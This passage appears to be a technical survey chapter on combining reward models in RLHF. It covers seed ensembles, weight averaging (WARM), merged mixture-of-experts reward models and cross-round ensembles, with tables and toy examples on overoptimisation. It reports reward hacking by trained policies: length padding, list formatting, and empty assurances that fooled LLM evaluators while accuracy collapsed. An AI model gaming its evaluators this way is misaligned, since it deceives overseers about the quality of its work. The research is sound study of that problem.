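The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n). On average, the chosen response's score therefore exceeds its quality by at most this much, apart from any constant that applies to the whole prompt. The expected loss in quality relative to the best of the n responses is at most twice this bound, because the chosen response may have a large positive error and the best one a large negative error.

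The table gives the bound on the expected largest error when each model's error has a variance of 1.

| Reward | v | n = 32 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Five models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Unlimited models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.63 |
| Five models, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.67 |

An ensemble of unlimited size whose models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 has the same bound at 1,024 samples as a single model has at 32. A developer who switches to the ensemble and also raises the number of samples from 32 to 1,024 can therefore lose all the extra protection.

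These are upper bounds, so the real loss may be smaller and may grow differently. The loss is relative to the best sampled response, which improves as n increases, so gold reward can keep rising while the loss grows, as it does when the error is purely regressional. The bound also extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors on each new response still average zero given everything that came before. PPO can easily break that condition because it moves the policy towards the kinds of response that the reward models overrate.

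### Measuring shared errors in real reward models

Measuring errors requires what Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, a stand-in for a response's true quality such as a gold model's score. Any mistake in the anchor looks like a mistake that every member of the ensemble shares. If the anchor underrates a response by 1 point, all the members appear to overrate it by 1 point.

Suppose five reward models have independent errors with variance 1, and the anchor has independent errors with variance 0.5. Each model's measured error then has variance 1.5, and any two have covariance 0.5, so the correlation appears to be 0.33. The ensemble therefore appears equivalent to 2.1 independent models instead of five. An anchor that shares the ensemble's errors makes the ensemble look better than it is.

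Using two anchors fixes the first problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The covariance between the errors measured with one anchor and those measured with the other then excludes both anchors' noise. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, noise in a single anchor raised the estimate to as much as 1.63, while the estimate from two anchors never exceeded 0.623. But independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors, and the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two gold models that disagree this much could rank reward functions quite differently.

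They then tested ensembles drawn from five public reward models built on DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral, with a Llama-based reward model as the anchor. Two small language models wrote the responses, and each ensemble picked the one it scored highest out of 32. In the table, overstatement is how far the ensemble's score for its choice exceeded the anchor's, and loss is how far the anchor's score for that choice fell below its highest score among the 32 responses. Scores are standardised.

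| Source of responses | Reward models | Effective size | Overstatement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The four models together had an effective size of about 1.5 independent models. They reduced overstatement by 33% and 46% but loss by only 10% and 16%, so the accuracy of the scores improved more than the choices did. The test used only one set of four models, so some of the difference may come from which models it added, and noise in the anchor may have made the effective size look too small.

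A second test avoided the anchor problem by using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers. SmolLM2 generated 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct solution. The best single reward model, which Afrin and Shihab selected on other problems, picked a correct solution to 9 problems. The mean of all five models picked a correct solution to 12, and the minimum and the disagreement penalty each did so for 13. A difference of one problem is no evidence that these two conservative objectives are better than the mean. Over all possible combinations of the five models, using all five beat using one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Averaging seems to help, but every objective still picked a wrong solution to more than 30 of the 44 problems that had a correct one.

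### Different pretraining seeds

Most reward model ensembles start from a single pretrained language model, so their members share whatever that model learned. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether members that differ from the start of pretraining make more independent errors. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The versions differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task and size.

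The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are factually consistent with the article. The reward models learned from human preference labels in the first two tasks, and from labels on single examples instead of comparisons in the third.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out labels but differed more when used for optimisation. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 points over a single sample. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 points when measured by models with different pretraining. Models that differed only in fine-tuning seed therefore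 detected less than half as much overestimation as models with different pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter reward models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. The table shows how often the chosen response beat an ordinary sample from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model.

| Reward function | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Assistant, pretraining seeds | Assistant, fine-tuning seeds |
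|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Mean less standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

A single reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3% on summaries (best of 64) and 77.9% on the assistant task (best of 32). On summaries, varying the fine-tuning seed raised the mean objective's win rate by 2.0 points, and varying the pretraining seed as well raised it by 4.7. The mean was the best objective in every column. The minimum and the penalty did slightly better only on summaries with the smallest models, where a single model's errors were probably more erratic.

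Ensembles made a bigger difference under PPO, which moves the policy much further. The next table shows the larger T5 model's reward for policies trained on the mean objective until they had roughly converged, with progressively weaker KL penalties.

| Task and size of reward models | KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770M | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
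| Summaries, 770M | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Summaries, 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Assistant, 220M | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Assistant, 220M | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Assistant, 220M | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With the 770-million-parameter models, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 caused overoptimisation except in ensembles whose members had different pretraining. With the smallest models, even those ensembles overoptimised, although the reward fell much less. This result is less favourable than that of Coste and colleagues, who found that an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation. They took their labels from a gold model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for these two tasks.

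The larger T5 model was trained on the same labels as the ensemble, so it may share some of the members' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared responses using PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those labels. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' responses above a single model's. For summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling, it rated ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds above the other kind, but on the assistant task the two kinds did not differ significantly. Under PPO, PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimisation than the T5 scores did, which suggests that the figures in the tables make all the reward functions look better than they are.

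Pretraining five models costs far more than fine-tuning one model five times. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others could avoid the expense, but a developer who needs a larger reward model would need other pretrained models. The obvious alternative is to use existing language models from different developers.

### Failures that every member learned

On the factual consistency task, ensembles gave only small gains, and it made little difference which seed varied. All the reward models had learned that short summaries rarely contradict the article, so every policy found the same way to a high score. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for similar patterns in policies trained with 770-million-parameter reward models, and found five that the ensemble did not prevent:

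- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary had in common with the post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries left out more of the article's numbers.

On Reddit summaries, training turned weak patterns in the data into extreme behaviour. Preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more from the post. So this looks like extremal Goodhart, with every model extending the patterns too far.

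Disagreement between the models gives little warning here. Suppose three models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every ten extra words. At 100 extra words, their average bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation between them is 0.8. Both grow in proportion to length, so subtracting the standard deviation removes only about 8% of the bonus at any length. Subtracting half the variance does eventually stop the policy from adding words, because variance grows with the square of length, but only at about 1,500 extra words. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses that are hard to classify as good or bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

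### Evaluators from different developers

Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K without showing it the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability of the reply "Yes". With the current policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions now contained many repeated answers and unsupported claims that the result was the only logical conclusion.

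Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the current policy and fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had learned empty forms of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

Averaging logarithms already makes this objective fairly conservative. If three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the average reward is −1.16. A solution that all four give a 60% chance gets −0.51. One very low probability could therefore have made the exploit unattractive, so the collapse suggests that none of the four evaluators gave it one. All four were general language models that had not been trained to detect false solutions, and Rentschler and Roberts suspect that such models share a tendency to agree with whatever they are asked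 to confirm. Reward models trained on careful human comparisons might be less vulnerable to this particular exploit.

A small amount of outside information worked much better than extra evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and included the correct answer in its prompt for a random share of the problems. Accuracy remained stable throughout the extended training when the evaluator had the answers to 10% of problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. A policy that relies on empty assurances loses reward whenever the evaluator can see the correct answer, and because those problems are chosen at random, the policy can't learn to give empty assurances only on the others. Most requests to an assistant have no answer that a program can check, so in RLHF the outside information has to come from new human labels, which can also contain shared errors.

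## Averaging the weights of reward models

Weight averaging combines reward models before policy optimisation begins, by averaging their parameters instead of their scores. If φ₁ to φₖ are the parameters of k reward models, the rewards are

- mean objective: [r(x, y; φ₁) + ... + r(x, y; φₖ)] / k
- weight averaging: r(x, y; φ_avg), where φ_avg = (φ₁ + ... + φₖ) / k.

The score from the weight-averaged model would equal the average of the individual models' scores if a score were a linear function of the parameters. In a neural network it isn't, because each layer multiplies its own weights by the output of the previous layer.

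### Averaged weights and averaged scores

A toy reward model, r(x) = a × b × x, has two weights. The weight b stands for the transformer, which turns the input into a feature, and a stands for the head, which turns the feature into a score. The table compares the two kinds of average for three pairs of these models at x = 1.

| Weights (a, b) of the two models | Their scores | Mean of the scores | Average weights | Score from average weights |
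|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (3, 1) | 3 and 3 | 3 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9) | 3.99 and 3.99 | 3.99 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 4 and 4 | 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The difference between the last column and the mean score is (a₁ − a₂)(b₂ − b₁)/4. The models in the second row are one-tenth as far apart as those in the first, so the difference is one-hundredth as large. In large networks too, a score changes almost linearly with the parameters over a small enough region of parameter space, so averaging the parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging the scores. The remaining difference grows roughly with the square of the distance between the models.

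Weight averaging can fail badly. In the third row, the two models agree on the score of every input, but averaging their weights produces a model that scores every input zero.

### Linear mode connectivity

Weight averaging therefore depends on what lies between the trained models. The points on the straight line between two models have parameters (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1, and the average is the midpoint. The models are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low all along this line ("mode" here means a setting of the parameters at which training has settled). Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, use a measure called barrier height, which is the largest value along the line of

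loss at λ − [(1 − λ) × loss of model 1 + λ × loss of model 2].

Suppose two reward models have Bradley-Terry losses of 0.50 and 0.54, and the model with their averaged weights has a loss of 0.69. The barrier at the midpoint is 0.17. The averaged model does no better than one that gives every response the same score, which also has a loss of 0.69.

Networks trained separately from scratch usually have a loss barrier between them. One reason is that they may compute the same feature with different neurons, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that a straight low-loss path typically exists only if the networks share the early part of their training or if one network's neurons are reordered to match the other's. According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), researchers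 first found such paths between networks that had trained together for a short time before separating.

A shared pretrained model provides this common start. Each neuron begins with the same role in every copy, and fine-tuning usually changes that role only a little. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch, saved it at several stages and fine-tuned two copies from each stage. The longer the pretraining, the better the models on the line between the two copies performed.

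Shared pretraining doesn't guarantee connectivity, though. Juneja and colleagues studied classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another. They all started from the same BERT model and differed only in the random seed, which set the head's initial weights and the order of the data. The classifiers still fell into two groups, each well connected internally but separated from the other by large barriers. One group relied on shared words, so it might predict that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge". The other used syntax. Further training mostly drove the groups apart.

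*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) similarly reports that fine-tuning with a large learning rate can create a barrier between a model and its pretrained version, and that the two then respond to different cues. This complicates weight averaging because reward models that judge responses differently are the most useful in an ensemble but may be the hardest to average.

Initialising the heads separately adds to the risk. In the toy model, suppose that a starts at 0.1 in one run and −0.1 in another. To raise the score of a good response, training increases b in the first run and decreases it in the second. The runs can end at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which are equally good, but their average, (0, 0), is useless. Real pretrained features are unlikely to flip completely, but different random heads can still push them in different directions.

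Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, reduced this risk by first training a head with the transformer fixed (linear probing), then starting every reward model from that head. Wolf and colleagues average reward models across rounds but initialise the heads randomly, so their averages may be less reliable.

### How WARM makes its members differ

WARM stands for weight averaged reward models. The members must be close enough to average but different enough for their errors to cancel. Ramé and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, varied four things:

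- the order of the training data
- the learning rate, which was 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001
- the dropout rate (the share of activations that training randomly sets to zero), which was 5% or 10%
- the starting checkpoint, taken after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of a single supervised fine-tuning run.

They call the last of these Baklava, because a diagram of the runs diverging and merging is diamond-shaped, like the pastry. They also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward model's training run, which takes less compute, but the gain was smaller because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar.

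The task was to summarise Reddit posts from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues generated the preference labels with PaLM-L, a large Google language model, giving it each pair of summaries in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. They trained ten small PaLM reward models and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 new pairs. When they averaged six models, they used the six most accurate.

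The new pairs came from a mixture of policies, including some already trained with RLHF, so they tested the reward models on unfamiliar responses. On these pairs, averaging two models' weights was about as accurate as averaging their scores. Both methods were more accurate than either model alone, but by less than 1 percentage point, on an accuracy of about 76%.

### Corrupted labels and the claim about memorisation

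Ramé and colleagues next swapped 25% of the training labels, retrained the reward models and combined them in pairs. Weight averaging memorised less of the training set than score averaging did. It reproduced fewer of the swapped labels, by several percentage points in some cases, and was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs. It also generalised a little better, with accuracy on the new summaries higher by at most about 2 points.

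Their explanation uses a simplified model much like the toy one above, in which a training run learns a given feature with probability p. The feature's weights in the transformer and in the head are both 1 if the run learns it and both 0 if not. The score multiplies these two weights, so each run gives the feature a weight of 1 or 0, and averaging the scores of many runs gives it a weight of p. Weight averaging instead sets both the transformer's weight and the head's weight to p, so the feature's weight in the score is p².

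| Share of runs that learn the feature | Its weight in the mean score | Its weight after weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Whether a model memorises a particular label tends to depend on chance in a single run, so p is low and weight averaging nearly removes the memorised label. Under similar assumptions, a network with L layers would give the feature a weight of p to the power L, making the effect even stronger. The assumptions are crude, since real features are neither fully present nor fully absent, but the prediction matches the test with corrupted labels.

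If every run learns to reward length, weight averaging keeps that bias at full strength (first row of the table). Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give summary length as their example.

The same formula suggests that weight averaging can strengthen a shared bias relative to features that only some runs learn. Suppose all runs learn to reward length, but only 60% learn to check whether a summary contradicts the post. Length then has 1.7 times the weight of factual accuracy in the mean score, and 2.8 times after weight averaging. The method suppresses memorised labels, but it also suppresses subtle features that only some runs learn, which can be valuable.

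Ramé and colleagues connect their result to research on invariance, which looks for features that predict the right answer in many environments, on the grounds that these are more likely to be causal. But WARM's runs are all trained on the same labels. If longer summaries happened to win more often in that dataset, every run would be trained on the same coincidence, and their agreement wouldn't be evidence that people value length. Experiments that randomly swap labels can't test for this kind of bias.

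### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Ramé and colleagues used a larger, separately pretrained PaLM reward model as the gold reward, and it matched 80.1% of the labels on the new summaries. They also used PaLM-L to compare summaries directly.

The best-of-n tests used two policies, one based on PaLM with up to 8 samples per post and one based on T5 with up to 1,000. The usual formula gives KL divergences of 1.2 and 5.9 nats for these maximums. Averaging two models' weights achieved a higher gold reward than averaging the same models' scores, and averaging six models' weights achieved a higher reward still. Summaries chosen by weight averages beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of PaLM-L's comparisons. WARM also did better in a separate test where the gold model supplied the training labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

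Ramé and colleagues trained the policy with a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm simpler than PPO. Weight averaging raised the peak gold reward and delayed its collapse, but did not prevent overoptimisation. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further than averaging six, but the peak was no higher. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the four extra models were the least accurate. The best KL coefficient was lower for a weight average than for a single model, so the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell.

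After 3,500 steps, the policy trained on the six-model average beat the supervised model in 99.8% of comparisons. In WARM's headline result, it also beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons.

That figure is good evidence that averaging six models is better than using one, but much weaker evidence that averaging weights is better than averaging scores, because averaging the six models' scores might have produced much of the same gain. Ramé and colleagues limited their score ensembles to two models to save compute, so the fairest comparison is between the two ways of combining the same two models. In that comparison, the policy trained with averaged scores overoptimised early and had a clearly lower gold reward than the policy trained with the weight-averaged model. This favours weight averaging, but it comes from one pair of models on one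 task.

PaLM-L also supplied the training labels, so its verdicts can't be used to detect a mistaken preference that the reward models learned from it. The members were chosen by their accuracy on 92,000 further pairs, another advantage that many developers would lack, especially in a first round, when no RLHF policy exists to write such summaries. But the single-model baseline had the same advantage, because it was the most accurate of the ten.

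In a smaller test, Ramé and colleagues trained one reward model only on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and another only on its harmlessness comparisons. Interpolating between their weights produced a model that could judge both qualities. Reward models trained on different data can therefore sometimes be averaged, although two fixed datasets are an easier case than labels collected as the policy changes.

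### Merging models with different goals

*Merge and Guide* (2025) later applied weight averaging to value models, which predict the eventual reward of an unfinished response and so can guide a language model as it writes. Merged value models closely matched ensembles of the same models when balancing helpfulness against harmlessness. Merging did better than the ensemble with one type of value model on a trade-off involving summaries, while the ensemble did slightly better with another type on a trade-off involving humour.

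*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) merges a text reward model with a model that can interpret images, aiming to give one model the abilities of both. It uses 400 examples to choose how much weight each model receives. Neither application tests whether averaging several models of the same goal reduces overoptimisation.

### Upcycling and merging

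Another approach creates the members inside one network. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router decides which of them process each token. "Upcycling" means building such a model by copying layers of an ordinary one. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, upcycle a supervised model into a reward model and then merge the experts back together:

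1. They make eight copies of the feed-forward part of each upcycled layer. One is a shared expert that processes every token, and the router chooses two, four or six of the other seven.
2. They train the network on preference labels. The shared expert contributes 75% of the layer's output, and the chosen experts contribute the rest.
3. They average the experts' parameters. The shared expert keeps its weight of 75%, and the other seven divide the remaining 25% in proportions learned from 1,000 preference pairs.

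The result is an ordinary reward model of the original size. The experts start out identical and train under a single head, which avoids the problem of separately initialised heads. They also share every other part of the network and all the labels, so they may make many of the same errors.

Fu and Xue tested the method on AlpacaFarm with a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model and 3,000 PPO steps. Merging four or six chosen experts generally led to a higher gold reward than any of the three score-based objectives, each of which used four reward models. The merged model also did better than WARM, though their version of WARM averaged only three models with different learning rates. Gold reward still peaked and then fell. The gold model was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed errors they had in common.

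GPT-4.1 nano then compared the final policies' answers. The table gives the results for the merged model trained with six chosen experts.

| Opponent | Merged model wins | Ties | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no PPO | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Mean objective | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Minimum objective | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
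| Disagreement penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The merged model's advantage over the mean objective is small. With four chosen experts, it won 11.8% of comparisons to the mean objective's 17.1%, even though its gold rewards were higher in that case too.

The accuracy results also need careful interpretation, because some of the baselines were worse than random guessing. The single TinyLlama model matched only 44.6% of preferences on Anthropic's helpfulness data, while the best merged model matched 57.6%. With a small Qwen model, merging raised accuracy on the harmlessness data from 38.6% to 50.8%, which is about the same as random guessing.

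It is also unclear how much merging contributes. With six chosen experts, the merged model reached a higher peak gold reward than the unmerged network but then declined, while the unmerged network's gold reward generally kept rising. The result also depended on the shared expert's weight. When that weight was 10%, leaving most of the influence to the other seven experts, the proxy reward rose while the gold reward fell. This setting should have done well if averaging many different experts were the main protection.

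### What each option costs

The table compares resource use in general terms. The figures in brackets assume reward models with 7 billion parameters, two bytes per parameter and k = 4.

| Reward function | Memory during policy optimisation | Forward passes per response | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 model (14 GB) | 1 | 1 run |
| k models with combined scores | k models (56 GB) | k (4) | k runs (4) |
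| Weight average of k models | 1 model (14 GB) | 1 | k runs (4) |

Fu and Xue's measurements with TinyLlama agree closely with the first two rows of the table. A single model took about one hour to train and 382 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 responses, while an ensemble of four took about four hours and 1,544 milliseconds. Their merged model took about two hours to train and scored a batch as quickly as a single model. WARM can require more training than the table shows, because the six-model average took ten training runs.

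In iterated RLHF the models from earlier rounds already exist, so averaging them requires no extra training. A developer doesn't need to store them all either, because the average can be updated each round:

new average = old average + (φₖ − old average) / k.

A weight-averaged reward model needs less memory and scoring time than an ensemble, but it gives each response only one score. With no lowest score to take or variance to penalise, it cannot support a conservative objective by itself. Weight averaging also excludes models with different architectures or separate pretraining, whose errors tend to have less in common.

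A developer who wants some warning of errors could divide six models into two groups of three, average the weights within each group and take the lower of the two scores. This needs two forward passes instead of six. But averaging removes some of the differences between the groups, so their scores would disagree less often than those of two individual models. The developer could also estimate uncertainty from the averaged model's last layer, as Zhang, Ton and colleagues do for a single reward model.

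## Combining reward models from earlier rounds: the four-round experiment

Nearly all the evidence for combining reward models comes from seed ensembles, whose members are trained on the same labels and differ only in their random seed. A cross-round ensemble combines reward models from successive rounds, so its members also differ in when they were trained. In the basic version, each member is trained only on its own round's labels, and each round's labels compare responses from a different policy.

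### What an older reward model adds

A developer has no reason in advance to trust one member of a seed ensemble more than another, so it makes sense to weight them equally. In a cross-round ensemble, the newest member was trained on the responses most similar to the last policy's. An older member may still penalise an exploit that had disappeared from the policy's responses by the time the newest labels were collected. But it may also give low scores to a style of answer that the policy adopted later, because the older member's training data contained nothing like that style.

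Members of a seed ensemble disagree when the labels leave a response's score uncertain, but members of a cross-round ensemble also disagree when the newest model has learned something from the latest labels. The more those labels change the newest model's scores, the further it moves from the other members, and the more a disagreement penalty lowers the scores of the responses that the latest labellers preferred.

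Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theorem supporting the mean objective doesn't cover this case, because it requires reward models drawn independently from one distribution.

### Three responses scored by three rounds of reward models

In this invented example, the reward models from rounds 1, 2 and 3 each score the same three responses to one prompt. The models' scores have the same zero point.

| Response | True reward | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean | Minimum |
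|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Good | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.17 | 1.5 |
| Better, in a new style | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.17 | 0.5 |

The first reward model was trained on short answers, and labellers usually preferred the longer ones, so it rewards padding. The round 1 policy then padded its answers, labellers rejected them, and the second model learned to give padding a low score. Hardly any of the answers labelled in round 3 were padded, so the third model, trained only on those labels, has lost most of the second model's penalty on padding. However, only the third model's training data included the new style.

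The reward functions favour different responses. The newest model scores the best response highest. The mean is highest for the padded response, because two of the three models overrate it. The minimum is highest for the good response, because the first model's score of 0.5 for the new style rules that style out. With a disagreement penalty, the padded response scores highest if the coefficient on the variance is below 0.5, and the good one does if it is above. The best response doesn't score highest at any coefficient, because it has the same mean as the good one and more variance.

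If the policy cannot yet write in the new style, only the first two responses are available. The newest model gives the padded response a higher score than the good one (3.5 against 3), while the minimum gives the good one the higher score (1.5 against 1). So whether the older models help or hurt depends on whether the policy's responses include old exploits, new improvements or both.

With both, PPO can reinforce padding for a while even under the newest reward model. Suppose the policy pads 30% of its answers, writes good ones 60% of the time and uses the new style in the remaining 10%. Its average score under the newest model is 3.25. PPO reinforces answers that score above average, so it makes padded answers (0.25 above) and new-style answers (0.75 above) more common, and good answers less common.

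Averaging only the two most recent models gives 2.25, 2.5 and 3.0, which is the correct order. This short window keeps the correction from round 2 and drops the model that scores the new style incorrectly. It would fail for an exploit that labellers had corrected earlier but that had not appeared in the labels since. Pooling the data could also produce the correct order, because a third model trained on every label would learn from both the round 2 labels against padding and the round 3 labels favouring the new style.

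### What changes as rounds accumulate

Averaging the reward models with equal weights dilutes each new correction. Suppose the k − 1 older models each give an exploit a bonus of 1 point, and the newest penalises it by c points. The mean penalises the exploit only if c is greater than k − 1. In round 4 the penalty has to exceed 3 points, which on the Bradley-Terry scale means that a response containing the exploit would lose 95% of comparisons with an otherwise equal response. In round 10 it has to exceed 9 points, or 99.99% of comparisons, and real labels are rarely that consistent.

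The minimum objective reacts to a correction immediately, because one low score is enough, but it also keeps every old mistake of underrating. If each model independently had a 10% chance of badly underrating a particular good response, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.9^k,

which is 34% with four models and 65% with ten. Older models would probably underrate the same new styles, so the real figure should grow more slowly, but it can't fall as long as the developer keeps every model.

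### The four-round experiment

Wolf and colleagues tested these choices in what they describe as the first comprehensive study of overoptimisation in iterated RLHF. They used AlpacaFarm, which splits its 52,000 instructions into 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning, 20,000 for preference labels, 20,000 for policy optimisation and 2,000 for evaluation. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Most reward models had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million.

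Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled the policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels, then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they had the policy answer the 2,000 evaluation instructions and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model, which gives 20 points on each round's curve.

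Small models kept the computing time manageable. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took about 18 more. Running and scoring eight seeds of one configuration would therefore take nearly 18 days on one processor.

### More rounds and more data

The main result is that repeating RLHF helped. With pooled data and a policy restarted from the supervised model each time, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed in every round, and the policy reached a higher gold reward for the same KL divergence. The gains shrank over successive rounds and began to level off after the third. Some overoptimisation remained in the last round.

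Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, the round 1 policy's gold reward collapsed and became negative. The round 4 policy's gold reward stayed positive at high divergences, however Wolf and colleagues assembled the preference data.

This result includes a clean test of fresh labels. When the reward model learned only from the latest round, it had 1,000 labelled prompts in both round 1 and round 4, and the policy started from the same supervised weights both times. The main difference was which policy had written the labelled responses, and round 4 did significantly better. That supports the basic reason for running RLHF in rounds. It is also some evidence against the worry that training on the latest labels alone makes the policy cycle without improving.

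Wolf and colleagues compared ways of using the labels while always optimising the newest reward model and restarting the policy from the supervised model. Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the highest gold reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling evenly from all rounds, with the total kept to one round's worth, did only slightly better than using just the latest labels. The methods already ranked in this order in round 2.

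The gap between the last two is small, even though three-quarters of the sampled labels in round 4 came from earlier rounds. Replacing new labels with old ones therefore did no harm, and the size of the dataset mattered much more than its mix of old and new labels. Old labels may be unusually valuable here because the policy restarts each round, so its early responses resemble those in the round 1 data. A policy that continued from the previous round might benefit less from them.

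Wolf and colleagues also tried sampling so that every prompt appeared exactly once, which did slightly better than ordinary sampling between about 100 and 250 nats. This option only makes sense if successive rounds reuse the same prompts. In that case, pooling would give the reward model more pairs of responses per prompt instead of a wider range of prompts, so a developer who collects labels on new prompts every round might gain more from pooling.

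### Newest, mean, minimum and weight average

Changing the reward function made much less difference. With 70-million-parameter reward models, all the options performed similarly up to a KL divergence of about 50 nats. The mean objective did not significantly improve on the newest reward model alone, and it did not differ significantly from weight averaging except in the middle of the KL range. All three led to much better policies in round 4 than in round 1, but none matched a single reward model trained on pooled data.

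Wolf and colleagues say the result for the mean is consistent with what Coste and colleagues found within a single round. The result matches Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with the smallest reward models, where the mean barely helped, but not their best-of-n results, where averaging produced most of the gain.

The weight-averaging result is also less favourable than WARM's, perhaps because these reward models had separately initialised heads and learned from different policies' responses. Averaging the weights still worked about as well as taking the mean of the rewards, which suggests that the models were close enough to combine. The short training may also have helped, since five passes over 1,000 prompts can't move the weights very far.

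The minimum objective appears mainly in a comparison of reward model sizes. When Wolf and colleagues replaced the 70-million-parameter reward models with 160-million-parameter ones, the mean and minimum objectives improved more than any other option, and by round 4 both came close to the pooled baseline. They interpret this to mean that the benefits of combining reward models appear only once the models are expressive enough.

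This may be because an ensemble depends on every member, including those that score responses unlike their training data. If extra capacity helps an old model judge an unfamiliar style, the mean improves in proportion to that model's weight, and the minimum improves whenever that model had given the lowest score. The newest model scores fewer unfamiliar responses, so extra capacity should help it less. In the invented table, raising the round 1 model's score for the new style from 0.5 to 2.5 would give the best response the highest minimum.

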